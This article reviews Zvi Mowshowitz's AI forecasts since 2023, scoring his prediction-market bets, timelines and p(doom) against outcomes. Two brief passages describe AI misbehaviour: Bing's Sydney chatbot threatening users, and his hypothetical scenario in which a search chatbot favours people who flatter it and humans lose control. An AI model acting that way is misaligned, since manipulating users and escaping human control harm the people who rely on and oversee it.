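# Zvi Mowshowitz's AI forecasts since 2023: how they moved and how they compare with events

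## Who Mowshowitz is and how the forecasts can be checked

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer on artificial intelligence. He publishes a weekly newsletter on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, which began with AI #1 in February 2023 and reached AI #197 on 3 December 2026. In the newsletter and in separate posts, he reports AI news and argues about it. Much of his argument is about how fast AI systems will improve, what companies and governments will do about them, and how likely AI is to lead to human extinction. Some of his predictions include a number and a deadline, but many include neither, which makes it hard to say how good a forecaster he is.

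Before he wrote about AI, Mowshowitz spent about ten years playing and writing about the card game Magic: The Gathering for a living, according to the account of his career he gave the podcast host Patrick McKenzie in *Bet on it* (2024). He then moved on to sports betting, a short-lived medical start-up called MetaMed, the trading firm Jane Street Capital, and about a year of trading cryptocurrency. The betting is most relevant to forecasting, because a bettor has to put a probability on an event and compare it with the price on offer. A bettor can also decline to bet, and Mowshowitz told McKenzie that ninety-seven out of a hundred markets in a day might hold nothing of interest. Being selective is a sound way to make money, but the resulting record covers only questions on which the bettor already thought he had an edge.

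He also told McKenzie that he had worried since about 2007 about existential risk from AI, the danger that it destroys humanity or everything humanity values. His worry therefore long predates both the newsletter and the chatbots of 2022 and 2023.

### From Covid to AI

The newsletter succeeded a weekly series on Covid, which grew out of posts that Mowshowitz began in February 2020. The late issues of the Covid series included a short forecast of the next week's American cases and deaths, printed beside the previous week's forecast and the result. Mowshowitz's *Covid 2/16/23* (2023), for example, lists a forecast of 220,000 cases and 2,750 deaths and a result of 225,000 cases and 2,823 deaths. The AI newsletter did not continue this practice.

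The same issue opened with AI. Microsoft had released AI-assisted Bing search to a wider audience on 7 February, and its chatbot soon began to behave very strangely, as the programmer Simon Willison (2023) recalled in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing*. Its replies, under the name Sydney, included threats against users, stubborn insistence that the year was still 2022, and a declaration of love to a New York Times reporter. Mowshowitz wrote that he had half-joked about switching to weekly AI posts and that everyone who replied had taken him seriously. A week later, in *Covid 2/23/23* (2023), he ended the Covid series and the table with it, writing "No more formal predictions."

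*AI #1*, the first issue, was a news digest with opinions rather than a forecasting exercise. Its twenty sections covered the Sydney affair and the rest of that week's AI news. Mowshowitz called himself an amateur in the field and hoped to make "my level of confidence clear". He left out most technical material, as well as speculation about future paths to AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people).

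The format has changed little. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) opens with a summary of the week and a long table of contents, and some of its headings, such as "They Took Our Jobs", come from the first issue. Larger subjects now get their own posts, and the summary points readers to them. A prediction may appear anywhere, including in the summary, in a passing comment on someone else's essay, or in a review of a new model.

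### Prices, calls and p(doom)

Mowshowitz's predictions are easiest to check when he set them against a market price. A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so a price of 16 cents on a one-dollar contract amounts to a 16% chance. He mostly uses Manifold, where anyone can create a market at once but, as the *Forecasting Newsletter* (2022) pointed out, has to use play money. A related site, Metaculus, collects and scores probabilities without trading.

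In January 2024, in *2024 ACX Predictions*, Mowshowitz went through the questions of an annual forecasting contest run by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX). He began each answer with a blind prediction, a probability he wrote down before looking at any prediction market. He then checked the market and said whether he would buy (its probability was too low), sell (too high) or hold. For example, his blind prediction that an AI would win a coding contest that year was 10%. The market was at 16%, and he traded it down to 14% and entered 10% at Metaculus. He asked anyone comparing him with other forecasters to use his Metaculus numbers. He accidentally saw a few market prices before making his blind predictions, but he noted when that happened.

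The usual way to score probability forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a company will release a new model by June, while the market says 60%. If the company releases it, the forecaster scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the market (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it does not, the forecaster scores 0.64 and the market 0.36. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 each time. A forecaster who believes the chance is p but states q expects a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². That expression is smallest when q equals p, so overstating or understating one's confidence worsens the expected score.

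Forecasters call a rule with this property "proper". According to a column in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* series, Mowshowitz considered using Metaculus questions in his Covid posts but was put off by the site's scoring. The scoring was proper, but on many questions a user could gain points even with a maximally wrong answer, so users gained by answering those questions even if they knew nothing about them. Brier scores have a related weakness. Ten safe answers at 95% that all come true average 0.0025, while a forecaster who correctly gives each of ten events a 60% chance can expect a worse average, 0.24. Comparing averages makes sense only when two forecasters answered the same questions, and a market price can serve as the second forecast.

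A dated prediction without a probability is harder to score. In the same January 2024 post, Mowshowitz considered a prediction from the technology podcast Hard Fork that the American presidential election would be full of synthetic media and that it mostly would not matter. He agreed with the second half, writing, "It mostly won't matter this time around." A reader in 2025 could judge this claim, since it has a subject and, in effect, a deadline. But it can't be given a Brier score because it has no probability, and a grader who took it to mean 85% would be scoring the grader's own number. The reader can only call it right, wrong or partly right, and that verdict depends on how much "mostly" covers. Mowshowitz himself guessed that he would judge the whole prediction false while Casey Newton, the podcast host who had made it, would often judge it true, and he stayed out of the market.

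Timelines fall between the priced bets and the verbal calls in how easily readers can check them. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, such as AGI or superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work). If it gives a probability for each year, readers can score it as each year passes, but only as reliably as the author defined the level at the time. An archived copy of *AI #1* spells out the abbreviation AGI but sets no threshold for it, so two people who agree on everything a system can do may still disagree about whether it is AGI.

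P(doom) is a person's probability that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. In a note to the interview, McKenzie put his own near his probability of nuclear winter and added that Mowshowitz's was higher. A later profile, YesPress' *Zvi Mowshowitz* (2026), puts Mowshowitz's at 60–70% but doesn't say when or where he gave that figure.

Nobody can score a p(doom) estimate by waiting to see what happens. If the catastrophe comes, no one will be left to score the estimate, so the only outcome that can be scored is survival, which always favors the lowest estimate. Survival so far is also very weak evidence. Suppose one person puts p(doom) at 60% and another puts it at 10%, and both spread the risk evenly over the next thirty years. The first then gives humanity a 98% chance of surviving the coming year, and the second gives it 99.7%. If the year passes without catastrophe,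 the odds between the two views shift by less than 2%. Most statements of p(doom) also have no time limit, so there is no date by which they could be scored.

Readers can test the number only indirectly. They can check whether Mowshowitz used it for the same event each time, whether he changed it when he reported news that should have changed it, and whether the nearer-term predictions that support it came true, such as those about what the next systems would do or how companies would handle warnings.

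### What counts as evidence

A forecast should be judged only by wording that predates the outcome. Commoncog, a site on business judgement, explains that the researchers behind the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, fixed their rules in advance because people who know how things turned out build a tidy story and forget how unsure they had been. Authors can also change web pages after publishing them. The Substack text of *AI #1* includes a correction, missing from the archived copy, about a passage in Ukrainian; a reader had raised the point in a comment. The copy on LessWrong, a forum where Mowshowitz also posts, carried a note that he was still editing in response to late feedback. The correction is harmless, but a forecast could be changed in the same way, in which case a copy saved close to the original date would be better evidence than the live page.

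The original text is also more reliable than any later summary, including the author's. Mowshowitz told McKenzie that he made his joke about weekly AI posts when he had just written his last Covid post, but *Covid 2/16/23* already mentions the joke, a week before the series ended. The error is minor, but if he could misremember the order of two events in a friendly interview about a year later, he could also misremember a probability. A stranger's profile deserves even less trust. The YesPress profile, for example, applies its figure to "catastrophic or existential outcomes", which would include disasters that most people survive, so the probability should be higher than one for extinction.

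A year-end review is good evidence that an author made the forecasts it lists, but it doesn't reliably show how often he is right, because he chose which ones to include. A writer who looks back in December over fifty issues, even one acting in good faith, will remember the calls that came true. Someone who made two hundred calls by tossing a coin would still have about a hundred successes to list. The 30 winning and 12 losing markets that Mowshowitz counted for 2023 are better evidence, since Alexander's contest had set the questions.

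Readers can be less suspicious of admissions of error, because an author has little to gain by inventing them. In the January 2024 post, Mowshowitz wrote that until a few days before the 2022 invasion he had thought Russia unlikely to invade Ukraine, and he ranked this among his worst recent mistakes. This is an acknowledged update, meaning a change of view or an error that the author states in print. It differs from a change that a reader infers by comparing two posts, since the tone may have shifted without any change in belief.

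### Fixed questions and weekly commentary

Forecasts can be hard to judge even when the list of questions is fixed. In April 2020 Alexander published predictions on twenty questions, most of them about the pandemic, and Mowshowitz and a LessWrong user called Bucky answered the same ones. Mowshowitz, unlike Bucky, had seen Alexander's answers before giving his own. Alexander graded all three in February 2021, in another of Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* columns, on a logarithmic scale where answering 50% throughout earned zero and a perfect set about 14. Mowshowitz scored highest, but only barely above zero, and his score had been negative until a late change to the rules. All three had given at least an 80% chance to a quick result in the presidential election, and confident misses of that kind cancelled out the points from many good answers.

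The questions needed interpretation after the fact. One asked whether people would still widely consider New York the worst-hit American city. Alexander was inclined to say no, but Mowshowitz, who was one of the contestants, polled people and found that they did, and Alexander ruled yes on that evidence. A weekly column leaves far more room for interpretation than twenty questions written to be graded.

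With a fixed list of questions, anyone can see how many there were and which ones the forecaster got wrong. Nobody knows how many predictions Mowshowitz's 197 issues contain, and two careful readers would not extract the same ones. If he writes in forty issues that AI will keep improving quickly, a grader could also count that as forty correct forecasts, though it is closer to one because all forty would be right or wrong together.

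Some of Mowshowitz's remarks are almost impossible to refute. In AI #197, after news of a threat to current cryptography, he told readers that AI would gain new capabilities in ways they "were not considering in advance". This is probably true, and it may be useful to someone who assumes the opposite, but it has no date or threshold to check it against.

In other remarks, Mowshowitz makes a forecast and then takes most of it back. AI #1 has a thirteen-step story in which a chatbot much like Sydney becomes the main way people search, its answers favour those who praise it, people grow afraid to criticise it in public, and humans eventually lose control of the future to a search engine. He then says that he does not put much probability on this scenario or anything like it. If some of the early steps came true, readers could call the story either foresight or a false alarm, and his disclaimer,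 which gives no number, would not settle which is right.

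## Bets with a stated probability, 2023 and 2024

In February 2023 Mowshowitz went through the questions in Alexander's forecasting contest for that year, compared their probabilities on Manifold and Metaculus, and traded on Manifold where he disagreed with the price. Metaculus' *ACX 2023 Prediction Contest* (2022) lists fifty questions and leaves every outcome to Alexander's judgement. On Manifold, a trader who thinks 40% is too high can pay about M0.60 (M is the site's play money) for a NO share, which pays M1 if the event doesn't happen. Each purchase moves the price, so Mowshowitz usually reported both his stake and the probability at which he stopped buying.

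### The 2023 results

By his own count, Mowshowitz won 30 of the 42 markets he could evaluate and lost 12. His average win and average loss were both M185, for a profit of M3,330 (18 × M185). He won 71% of the time, but reported initially paying an average price of about 58%, which is how often a bettor with no edge over the market would expect to win.

That would be 24.4 wins out of 42. If the bets were independent, the standard deviation would be √(42 × 0.58 × 0.42) ≈ 3.2, so 30 wins is about 1.8 standard deviations above expectation. Someone with no edge would do at least that well about one time in twenty. But the bets weren't independent. Several depended on the war in Ukraine, and two were nearly the same bet, that Donald Trump would lead the Republican field at the end of the year and that Ron DeSantis would not. If the 42 bets carried only as much information as 30 independent ones,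 the same percentages would be 1.5 standard deviations above expectation, which is weak evidence of skill. Mowshowitz wrote "I assume I ran lucky", and he thought it might have helped that little happened in 2023 outside AI.

The comparison is also mismatched, because the 58% comes from the prices he first paid while the results include everything he traded later in the year. He admitted that the later trading gave him an unfair advantage. On a question about war deaths, his original bet earned M2 and his purchases in December brought the total to M50. He staked M200 on Twitter's revenue going up, realised his mistake, hedged cheaply and lost only M10. The M185 averages are therefore weak evidence of the quality of the February forecasts. The win rate is better evidence, since later trading mostly changed the size of a win or loss, not its direction.

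Mowshowitz did best when the market gave an event 25% or less and he bet that it was even less likely. Almost none of those events happened. His success on these bets may reflect a bias on Manifold as much as his own judgment. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a systematic tendency on the site to predict that things will happen when they don't. Anyone who routinely bought NO would have profited from this without knowing much about the subject. Mowshowitz knew of the pattern and recommended betting NO as a general policy on questions about leaders losing power.

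He could also see Metaculus' forecasts, which were more accurate than the Manifold prices he was betting against. Alexander (2024), in *Who Predicted 2023?*, ranked both sites as if they were contestants and placed Manifold at the 89th percentile and Metaculus at the 99.5th. In February 2023 Manifold gave a 40% chance that trouble at a Ukrainian nuclear plant would force an evacuation, and Metaculus gave 20%. Mowshowitz thought 40% was far too high, noted that Metaculus agreed with him, bought M500 of NO and ended up M285 ahead. Some of his profit must have come from trades like this, in which Metaculus' forecasters had already found the error. He declined to calculate his own calibration (whether events he called 70% likely happened 70% of the time) because he had anchored on the market's prices and would mostly be measuring the market's calibration.

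A contest score would settle some of this. Alexander suggested in *Open Thread 257* that it would be fun to compare well-known people's answers, and gave Mowshowitz as an example. Alexander's results post has scores for several known forecasters but none for Mowshowitz. It also includes a reason not to read much into a single good year. Five of the top fifteen contestants from 2022 entered again and finished, on average, at the 88th percentile, which Alexander took to mean that winners are good but need luck to win.

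### The AI questions of 2023

About six of the fifty questions concerned AI. Five of those had resolved when Mowshowitz tallied his results, and he made a net M104 on them, about 3% of his profit for the year. He made M941 on a single question about whether China would confirm 25 million Covid cases, because he noticed that China had stopped reporting numbers.

His clearest mistake was on Metaculus' *In 2023 will AI win a programming competition?*. He reasoned that progress had been impressive, that companies now had the money and motive to stage a public demonstration, and that the rules required only a report in a major news outlet. He bought M100 of YES, which moved the price to 42%, and said his gut estimate was 50% or more. No AI won a competition. He lost M74 and wrote that he "was clearly wrong", though he thought AI had become remarkably good at coding.

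Mowshowitz won M200 on whether anyone would release an AI video generator. The videos had to last at least ten seconds but didn't have to be good, so he put the chance in the low nineties and bought M1,000 of YES, which moved the price to 85%. In *Why 2023 Was AI Video's Breakout Year*, Moore (2024) counted no public text-to-video models at the start of the year and dozens of products at the end, though most made clips of only three or four seconds. Mowshowitz found the results "highly disappointing and rather useless". He had correctly predicted that companies would release video generators before they worked well.

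Mowshowitz lost his bet on deepfakes. Metaculus' *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage* (2022) asked whether such an attempt would make the front page of a major news source. He had often heard that this was about to happen and wondered why it hadn't, since voice copying was already "scary good". He put the probability at 35%, sold the market down to 39%, and lost M153 when it resolved yes. Metaculus also resolved its version yes. He didn't contest the result, but he could not tell which article had counted or who had been harmed. If neither was in fact clear, the loss shows that he misjudged how people would apply the rule, and it is little evidence of whether he underestimated deepfakes.

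On another question, Mowshowitz bet from the start on how the judge would rule. Alexander had bet one of his commenters that image models would soon master compositionality, the ability to put several described things together in the right arrangement. Alexander had already declared victory, but the judge, Edwin Chen, disagreed. Mowshowitz sided with Chen because a raven on someone's head is not on their shoulder, and he also suspected that Chen was applying a stricter standard than the wording required. He bought M270 of NO at around 71%. When he reviewed the year, the market was still open at 62%, so he tried the prompts on DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator. One picture clearly passed, two were doubtful, and two prompts seemed beyond the model's ability. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) resolved no on 14 January 2024, although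 forecasters there had put the chance at 90%.

The other two AI bets were easier. He made M58 by buying M500 of YES on OpenAI releasing GPT-4. He thought neither OpenAI nor Microsoft would let safety worries hold it back, and later thought the price should have been above 95%. He also made M73 by betting that self-driving taxis would not yet be carrying ordinary passengers through rush-hour traffic.

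He stated his probability, or something close to it, on three of these questions, which allows a rough Brier comparison with the market. If "low nineties" means 92%, his errors are 0.25 for the programming competition, 0.42 for deepfakes and 0.01 for video, an average of 0.23. The errors for the prices at which he stopped trading are 0.18, 0.37 and 0.02, an average of 0.19. His trades had moved those prices towards his view, so on the two questions he lost, the market was even more accurate before he bet.

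Mowshowitz also admitted a mistake on a question where he had not bet. In February 2023 he considered whether the S&P 500 index of American shares would end the year higher. He wrote that the effect of AI on established firms wasn't obvious in either direction, and he added one percentage point to the probability implied by the historical record. A year later he decided that the effect had been obvious and that he should have added a few points. In January 2024 he gave the index a 72% chance of rising, partly because of AI, while Manifold's estimate was 78%. The index rose by more than a fifth that year.

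### Blind predictions in January 2024

Mowshowitz concluded from the 2023 results that he had been too timid about disagreeing with the market. He therefore began most of the 2024 questions with a blind prediction. Unlike the 2023 bets, these predictions show his own judgement separately from the market's.

Mowshowitz gave an 85% chance that NASA's crewed Artemis II mission would approach the moon in 2024, having first heard of the mission a few minutes earlier. Traders on Manifold expected delays and put the chance at 17%. He cut his forecast to 22% for Metaculus and wrote that he had used the wrong comparison. Within days, NASA had postponed the flight and Metaculus had removed the question from the contest. He also gave Benjamin Netanyahu a 25% chance of remaining Israel's prime minister through 2024, when the market price was 53%. Netanyahu was still in office at the end of the year.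 When Mowshowitz published his forecasts, traders on a separate market favoured Manifold's prices to beat them on Brier score.

He answered three AI questions in the contest. A fourth, on whether a member of Congress would introduce a bill limiting the use of language models, was missing from his post until a Metaculus employee pointed it out in the comments.

The coding question was harder than the one he had got wrong the year before, since an AI now had to win a contest on Codeforces, a site where thousands of programmers compete. Mowshowitz put the chance at 10%, against the market's 16%, reasoning that AI had reached about the 85th percentile of contestants and that the 99.99th was more than a year away. *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (RyanBeck, 2024) resolved no, so his forecast was better than the market's. AI systems reached the top of such contests in 2025,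 so his estimate of more than a year was also right, though only narrowly.

Mowshowitz next gave a 35% chance that OpenAI would publish a description of Q*, a rumoured OpenAI project that newspapers had covered in late 2023. He thought OpenAI would have good reason to keep quiet if Q* was worth talking about, but that the bar for a "description" was low. The market was at 26%, and he deferred to it. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI publish information describing Q* (Q-Star) in 2024?* (2024) resolved no. OpenAI released a reasoning model called o1 that autumn, which may well have grown out of the same work, but didn't present it as Q*.

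The third question was whether Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, would still lead its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever had just taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Mowshowitz's gut feeling was that Sutskever expected advanced AI soon, saw OpenAI as the place that mattered and had no intention of leaving. He put the probability at 60%, the same as the market price. Sutskever left in May 2024 and founded a rival company. His departure made the answer no under the rules of the Manifold version, *Will Ilya Sutskever still lead OpenAI’s Superalignment team*, which relied on credible reports that he had left the role and not returned.

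### The Hard Fork questions

In the same post, Mowshowitz gave the probabilities he considered fair for predictions from the podcast Hard Fork, but he had already seen the market prices. He complained, correctly, that the questions were vague. One was whether a "lawless" chatbot would reach ten million daily users. He put this at 40%, against the market's 51%, but the answer depends on how many refusals a judge would allow a "lawless" chatbot. Another was whether Meta would drop its celebrity AI characters. He bet that it would, moving the market from 70% to 73%, and Meta did drop them, but he never stated his own probability.

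Casey Newton predicted that Google would mostly catch up with OpenAI in the quality of its language models and neutralise ChatGPT's lead. The market on this prediction, *Will Google mostly catch up to OpenAI in LLM quality*, required both rough equality between the companies' best models and a loss of market share for ChatGPT. Mowshowitz first sold, then changed his mind and put the chance near 45%, when the market price was 36%. He expected Google to take some market share but assumed OpenAI would find ways to stay ahead on quality. The market resolved no, but nearly the opposite had happened. Newton, grading himself in Platformer's *15 predictions for 2025*, found that Google had caught up on quality but had barely reduced OpenAI's market share.

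Newton also graded three of his other predictions. He was right that GPT-5 would begin training, which Mowshowitz and the market both put at 90%. He gave himself credit for predicting that Google's search results would get worse because Google could not detect AI-generated content, although he blamed Google's own AI summaries more. Mowshowitz had also put this at 90%, and thought only Google's own new AI model might prevent it. Newton marked himself "mostly wrong" for predicting that AI-generated sludge would take enough advertising money from digital media companies to cause waves of job losses. Mowshowitz had been more sceptical of this than the market, at about 50% against 67%.

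Of the Hard Fork questions, Mowshowitz was most confident on one unrelated to AI, whether Meta's Threads would overtake Twitter. He had already placed a large bet against it, including an order for 10,000 that another trader took at 15%. *Will Threads overtake X in daily active users* resolved no.

### Scoring the 2024 AI questions

Seven of the AI questions have both a stated probability and a usable outcome. The first three of Mowshowitz's probabilities below are blind estimates, and the other four are his fair values.

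| Question for 2024 | Mowshowitz | Manifold | Outcome | His Brier score | Market's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins a Codeforces contest | 10% | 16% | No | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| OpenAI describes Q* | 35% | 26% | No | 0.123 | 0.068 |
| Sutskever still leads Superalignment | 60% | 60% | No | 0.360 | 0.360 |
| Google catches up with OpenAI | 45% | 36% | No | 0.203 | 0.130 |
| GPT-5 begins training | 90% | 90% | Yes | 0.010 | 0.010 |
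| Search results get worse | 90% | 83% | Yes | 0.010 | 0.029 |
| AI sludge beats digital media | 50% | 67% | Mostly no | 0.250 | 0.449 |
| Average | | | | 0.138 | 0.153 |

Mowshowitz scores slightly better than the market overall. His average improves to 0.130 if his blind 35% for Q* is replaced with the 26% he accepted after seeing the market. On the three contest questions alone, however, the market did better, averaging 0.151 against 0.164 for his blind forecasts.

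Mowshowitz's lead over the market across the seven questions depends entirely on the question about sludge, which Newton graded "mostly wrong" rather than simply wrong. Without it, the market leads with an average score of 0.104 to his 0.119 (lower is better). Both do much better than answering 50% every time would, but seven questions are far too few to show which was the better forecaster of AI.

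## AI progress and timelines

Few of Mowshowitz's expectations about AI capabilities were ever compared with a market price, and some of the earliest had no date either. In March 2023, a month after starting the newsletter, he answered worried readers' questions in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023). Asked how long humanity had, he replied "Unknown". He described his own timeline only by comparison with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who would have been very surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2050. Mowshowitz called his own timelines "substantially longer and less confident", which implies a real chance that AGI would not arrive until the second half of the century, though it doesn't give a median.

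Mowshowitz did not think transformative AI was inevitable within his readers' lifetimes. Companies might run out of training data and of ways to improve their systems, or regulation and other barriers might keep AI out of much of the economy. He told readers to save for retirement, have children and avoid large debts other than a mortgage. This advice is weak evidence of his timeline. He thought it held even for people who expected doom within a decade, because they would still live long enough to regret having spent the money.

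He also recommended learning to code, and added that if AI wiped out demand for coders, everyone would have bigger problems. AI agents first became widely useful in coding, well before any general upheaval. By December 2025 Mowshowitz, who doesn't code, was having AI write a program whenever something about a website annoyed him.

In April 2023 Mowshowitz turned to agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps towards a goal. AutoGPT, a program that made GPT-4 set and pursue its own subtasks, had become the most popular project on the code-sharing site GitHub. *On AutoGPT* (2023) described the program as a prototype and sketched how such agents might develop. One reader commented that they agreed with the projected timeline, "including the difficulty of putting time units onto it". Anthropic and OpenAI released their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, about two years later. Mowshowitz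 had taken agents seriously early, but the timing of his forecast can't be tested because he gave no dates.

### DeepSeek and Amodei's forecast

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek's app topped the download charts, technology shares fell, and commentators announced that China had caught up. In *On DeepSeek's r1* (2025), Mowshowitz judged the model slightly below OpenAI's o1 and further behind o3, which he expected "in a month or two". In *DeepSeek: Don't Panic* (2025), he argued that investors were misreading the news because they didn't believe large advances in capability were coming.

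OpenAI released o3 in April, closer to three months later, and Mowshowitz thought it put the company firmly back in front. DeepSeek's later models that year caused no similar alarm. In December 2025 he estimated that DeepSeek had been about eight months behind the leading American companies, but he made that estimate in hindsight, so it doesn't count as a forecast. He thought people had panicked because r1 appeared just as reasoning models were starting, when a little computing power could produce a lot of progress, and they extrapolated from its best features.

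In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and nearly all of it within twelve. Mowshowitz wrote in AI #107 that he expected a lot of progress but "would still take the other side of that bet". Six months later, in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he put the actual share at about 40% of all code generated and 20–25% of code that went into production.

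He took little credit for this, writing that it had been an easy call and docking himself points for "hedging too much". He had given no probability in March, so nobody can measure how underconfident he was. A commenter objected that Amodei might have meant only the code written at Anthropic, where the prediction was more plausible. Mowshowitz thought Amodei had been wrong more about how fast people would adopt the technology than about what it could do, and he gave Anthropic's projections less weight afterwards, mainly on adoption.

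### GPT-5 and longer timelines

OpenAI promoted GPT-5 heavily before its release in August 2025, and many users were disappointed. Sriram Krishnan, a White House official, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong". Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had botched the launch and that GPT-5 was only an incremental improvement on o3. But it was a very large improvement on the original GPT-4. OpenAI had released one major intermediate model between GPT-3 and GPT-4 but several between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users were already used to most of the gain. The company had also designed GPT-5 to run cheaply rather than to be as large as possible, so it was a poor test of whether larger models would still be better.

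Mowshowitz conceded that Krishnan's view would be reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year. Events in 2026 showed he was right that the release did not mean progress had stalled.

His own timelines nevertheless got "modestly longer" that summer, he said in "Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom", an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*. He estimated that the chance of AGI in 2025 had fallen by a factor of ten or more in four months. His odds for 2026 and 2027 had also dropped, while those for AGI by 2030 had barely changed. Much of his probability of very early AGI had depended on sudden large jumps in capability, and none had come.

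Results in line with the trend can lengthen a timeline because they make a very fast path less likely. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI is on such a path, where a large jump would have a 75% chance of appearing within six months. On the ordinary path, the chance is only 10%. If six months pass with progress on trend and no jump, the probability of the fast path falls from 20% to about 6%.

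The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, pressed him on what seemed to be a jump in progress that July, when AI systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Mowshowitz replied that the third of the six problems, normally one of the two hardest, had been unusually manageable that year. The systems solved the first five problems and scored zero on the sixth, which gave them exactly the minimum score for gold.

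Other well-informed forecasters drew similar conclusions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) used data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. That length had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. Greenblatt had thought much faster growth possible, but saw neither that nor any very large jumps.

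### 2031, "loosely held"

In September 2025 Mowshowitz wrote that, if forced to name a year for "a typical AGI definition", he would pick 2031. He added that he had put little effort into the number and would have no right to be surprised if AGI came in 2028 or took much longer. He could see treating AGI in 2026 as effectively impossible, and he would lay large odds against 2027. Medians from 2028 to 2040 or beyond seemed defensible to him.

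This was a marked change from March 2023, when he had called his timelines substantially longer than Yudkowsky's. It was also closer to the sceptics' forecasts than the argument over GPT-5 suggested. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had just written in the New York Times that belief in imminent superintelligence was fading, expected AGI in 8 to 15 years. Mowshowitz took that to mean a median of about 2036, only five years later than his own. The two men disagreed more about whether such dates called for urgent action than about the dates themselves.

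People can disagree about whether a system meets "a typical AGI definition". When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball was willing to call it AGI. Mowshowitz disagreed, though he said he understood why someone might call it that.

On 31 August 2025, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had defended a much earlier date, writing that things were "pretty well on track" for powerful AI to be buildable by the end of 2026, with many copies running in 2027. He meant a system like the one Amodei had described in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work on tasks for days or weeks and run in millions of copies. Clark was predicting when companies could build such a system, not necessarily when the public could use it.

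Mowshowitz did not think this timeline was on track. He said he would be very surprised if things went that fast, though he couldn't rule it out. He was also surprised that Clark had not moved his date after Amodei's earlier predictions fell short. In late November 2026 Mowshowitz was still discussing the possibility that systems this powerful would arrive in 2027, so Clark's date will probably prove too early. This is open to some dispute because of the companies' unreleased models and the word "buildable". An error of a year or two would still be much smaller than the gap between Clark's date and 2031.

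### How other forecasters did on 2025

In the same post Mowshowitz criticised superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. In 2022 a group of them had given a 2.3% chance that AI would win IMO gold by 2025, and experts in the field had given 8.6%. Mowshowitz acknowledged that 2% events happen 2% of the time, but still considered the superforecasters' estimate unserious. He had told Labenz that the gold medal was narrow and unsurprising. The positions are compatible, since what was obvious by 2024 might not have been in 2022, but he cited no probability of his own from 2022 to compare with the superforecasters'.

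A group whose outlook was closer to Mowshowitz's did well at forecasting AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed a survey of 421 forecasters. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and three-quarters put the chance of advanced AI leading to an extremely bad outcome above 10%. Their median forecasts were close on several benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, but far too low on revenue.

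| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
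| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Mowshowitz's judgments about r1, GPT-5 and Amodei were about as accurate in direction, but he attached no numbers to them that could go in such a table. Half of the survey's respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. That standard is stricter than most definitions of AGI, so they expected faster progress than Mowshowitz did. However, respondents with early dates predicted the benchmarks no better than those with later dates, and one year's test scores are not enough to judge whether 2031 was a good guess.

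Better evidence came in October 2026, when Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of AI progress. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and that AI experts and he himself had expected somewhat slower progress. The heads of AI companies had expected slightly faster progress than occurred. What they predicted within six months tended to take between six and eighteen months.

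Mowshowitz's rejection of Amodei's coding forecast fits this pattern. His broader distrust of Anthropic's dates looks excessive. Multiplying Clark's sixteen months by Todd's factor of up to three puts the arrival of powerful AI between the end of 2026 and late 2029. The estimate is crude, and Clark's milestone isn't quite AGI, but 2031 is outside the range.

### The calls for 2026

At the end of 2025 Mowshowitz predicted that agents would make big leaps in 2026, "and not only for coding". The prediction about coding came true within months. In January Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, published forecasts for the year's progress in software engineering. By March she had concluded, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), that they were too low. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported a similar surprise in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They belong to the AI Futures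 Project, which wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which automated AI research leads rapidly to superintelligence. Kokotajlo moved his forecast for when companies would prefer AI to their entire software engineering staff from late 2029 to mid-2028.

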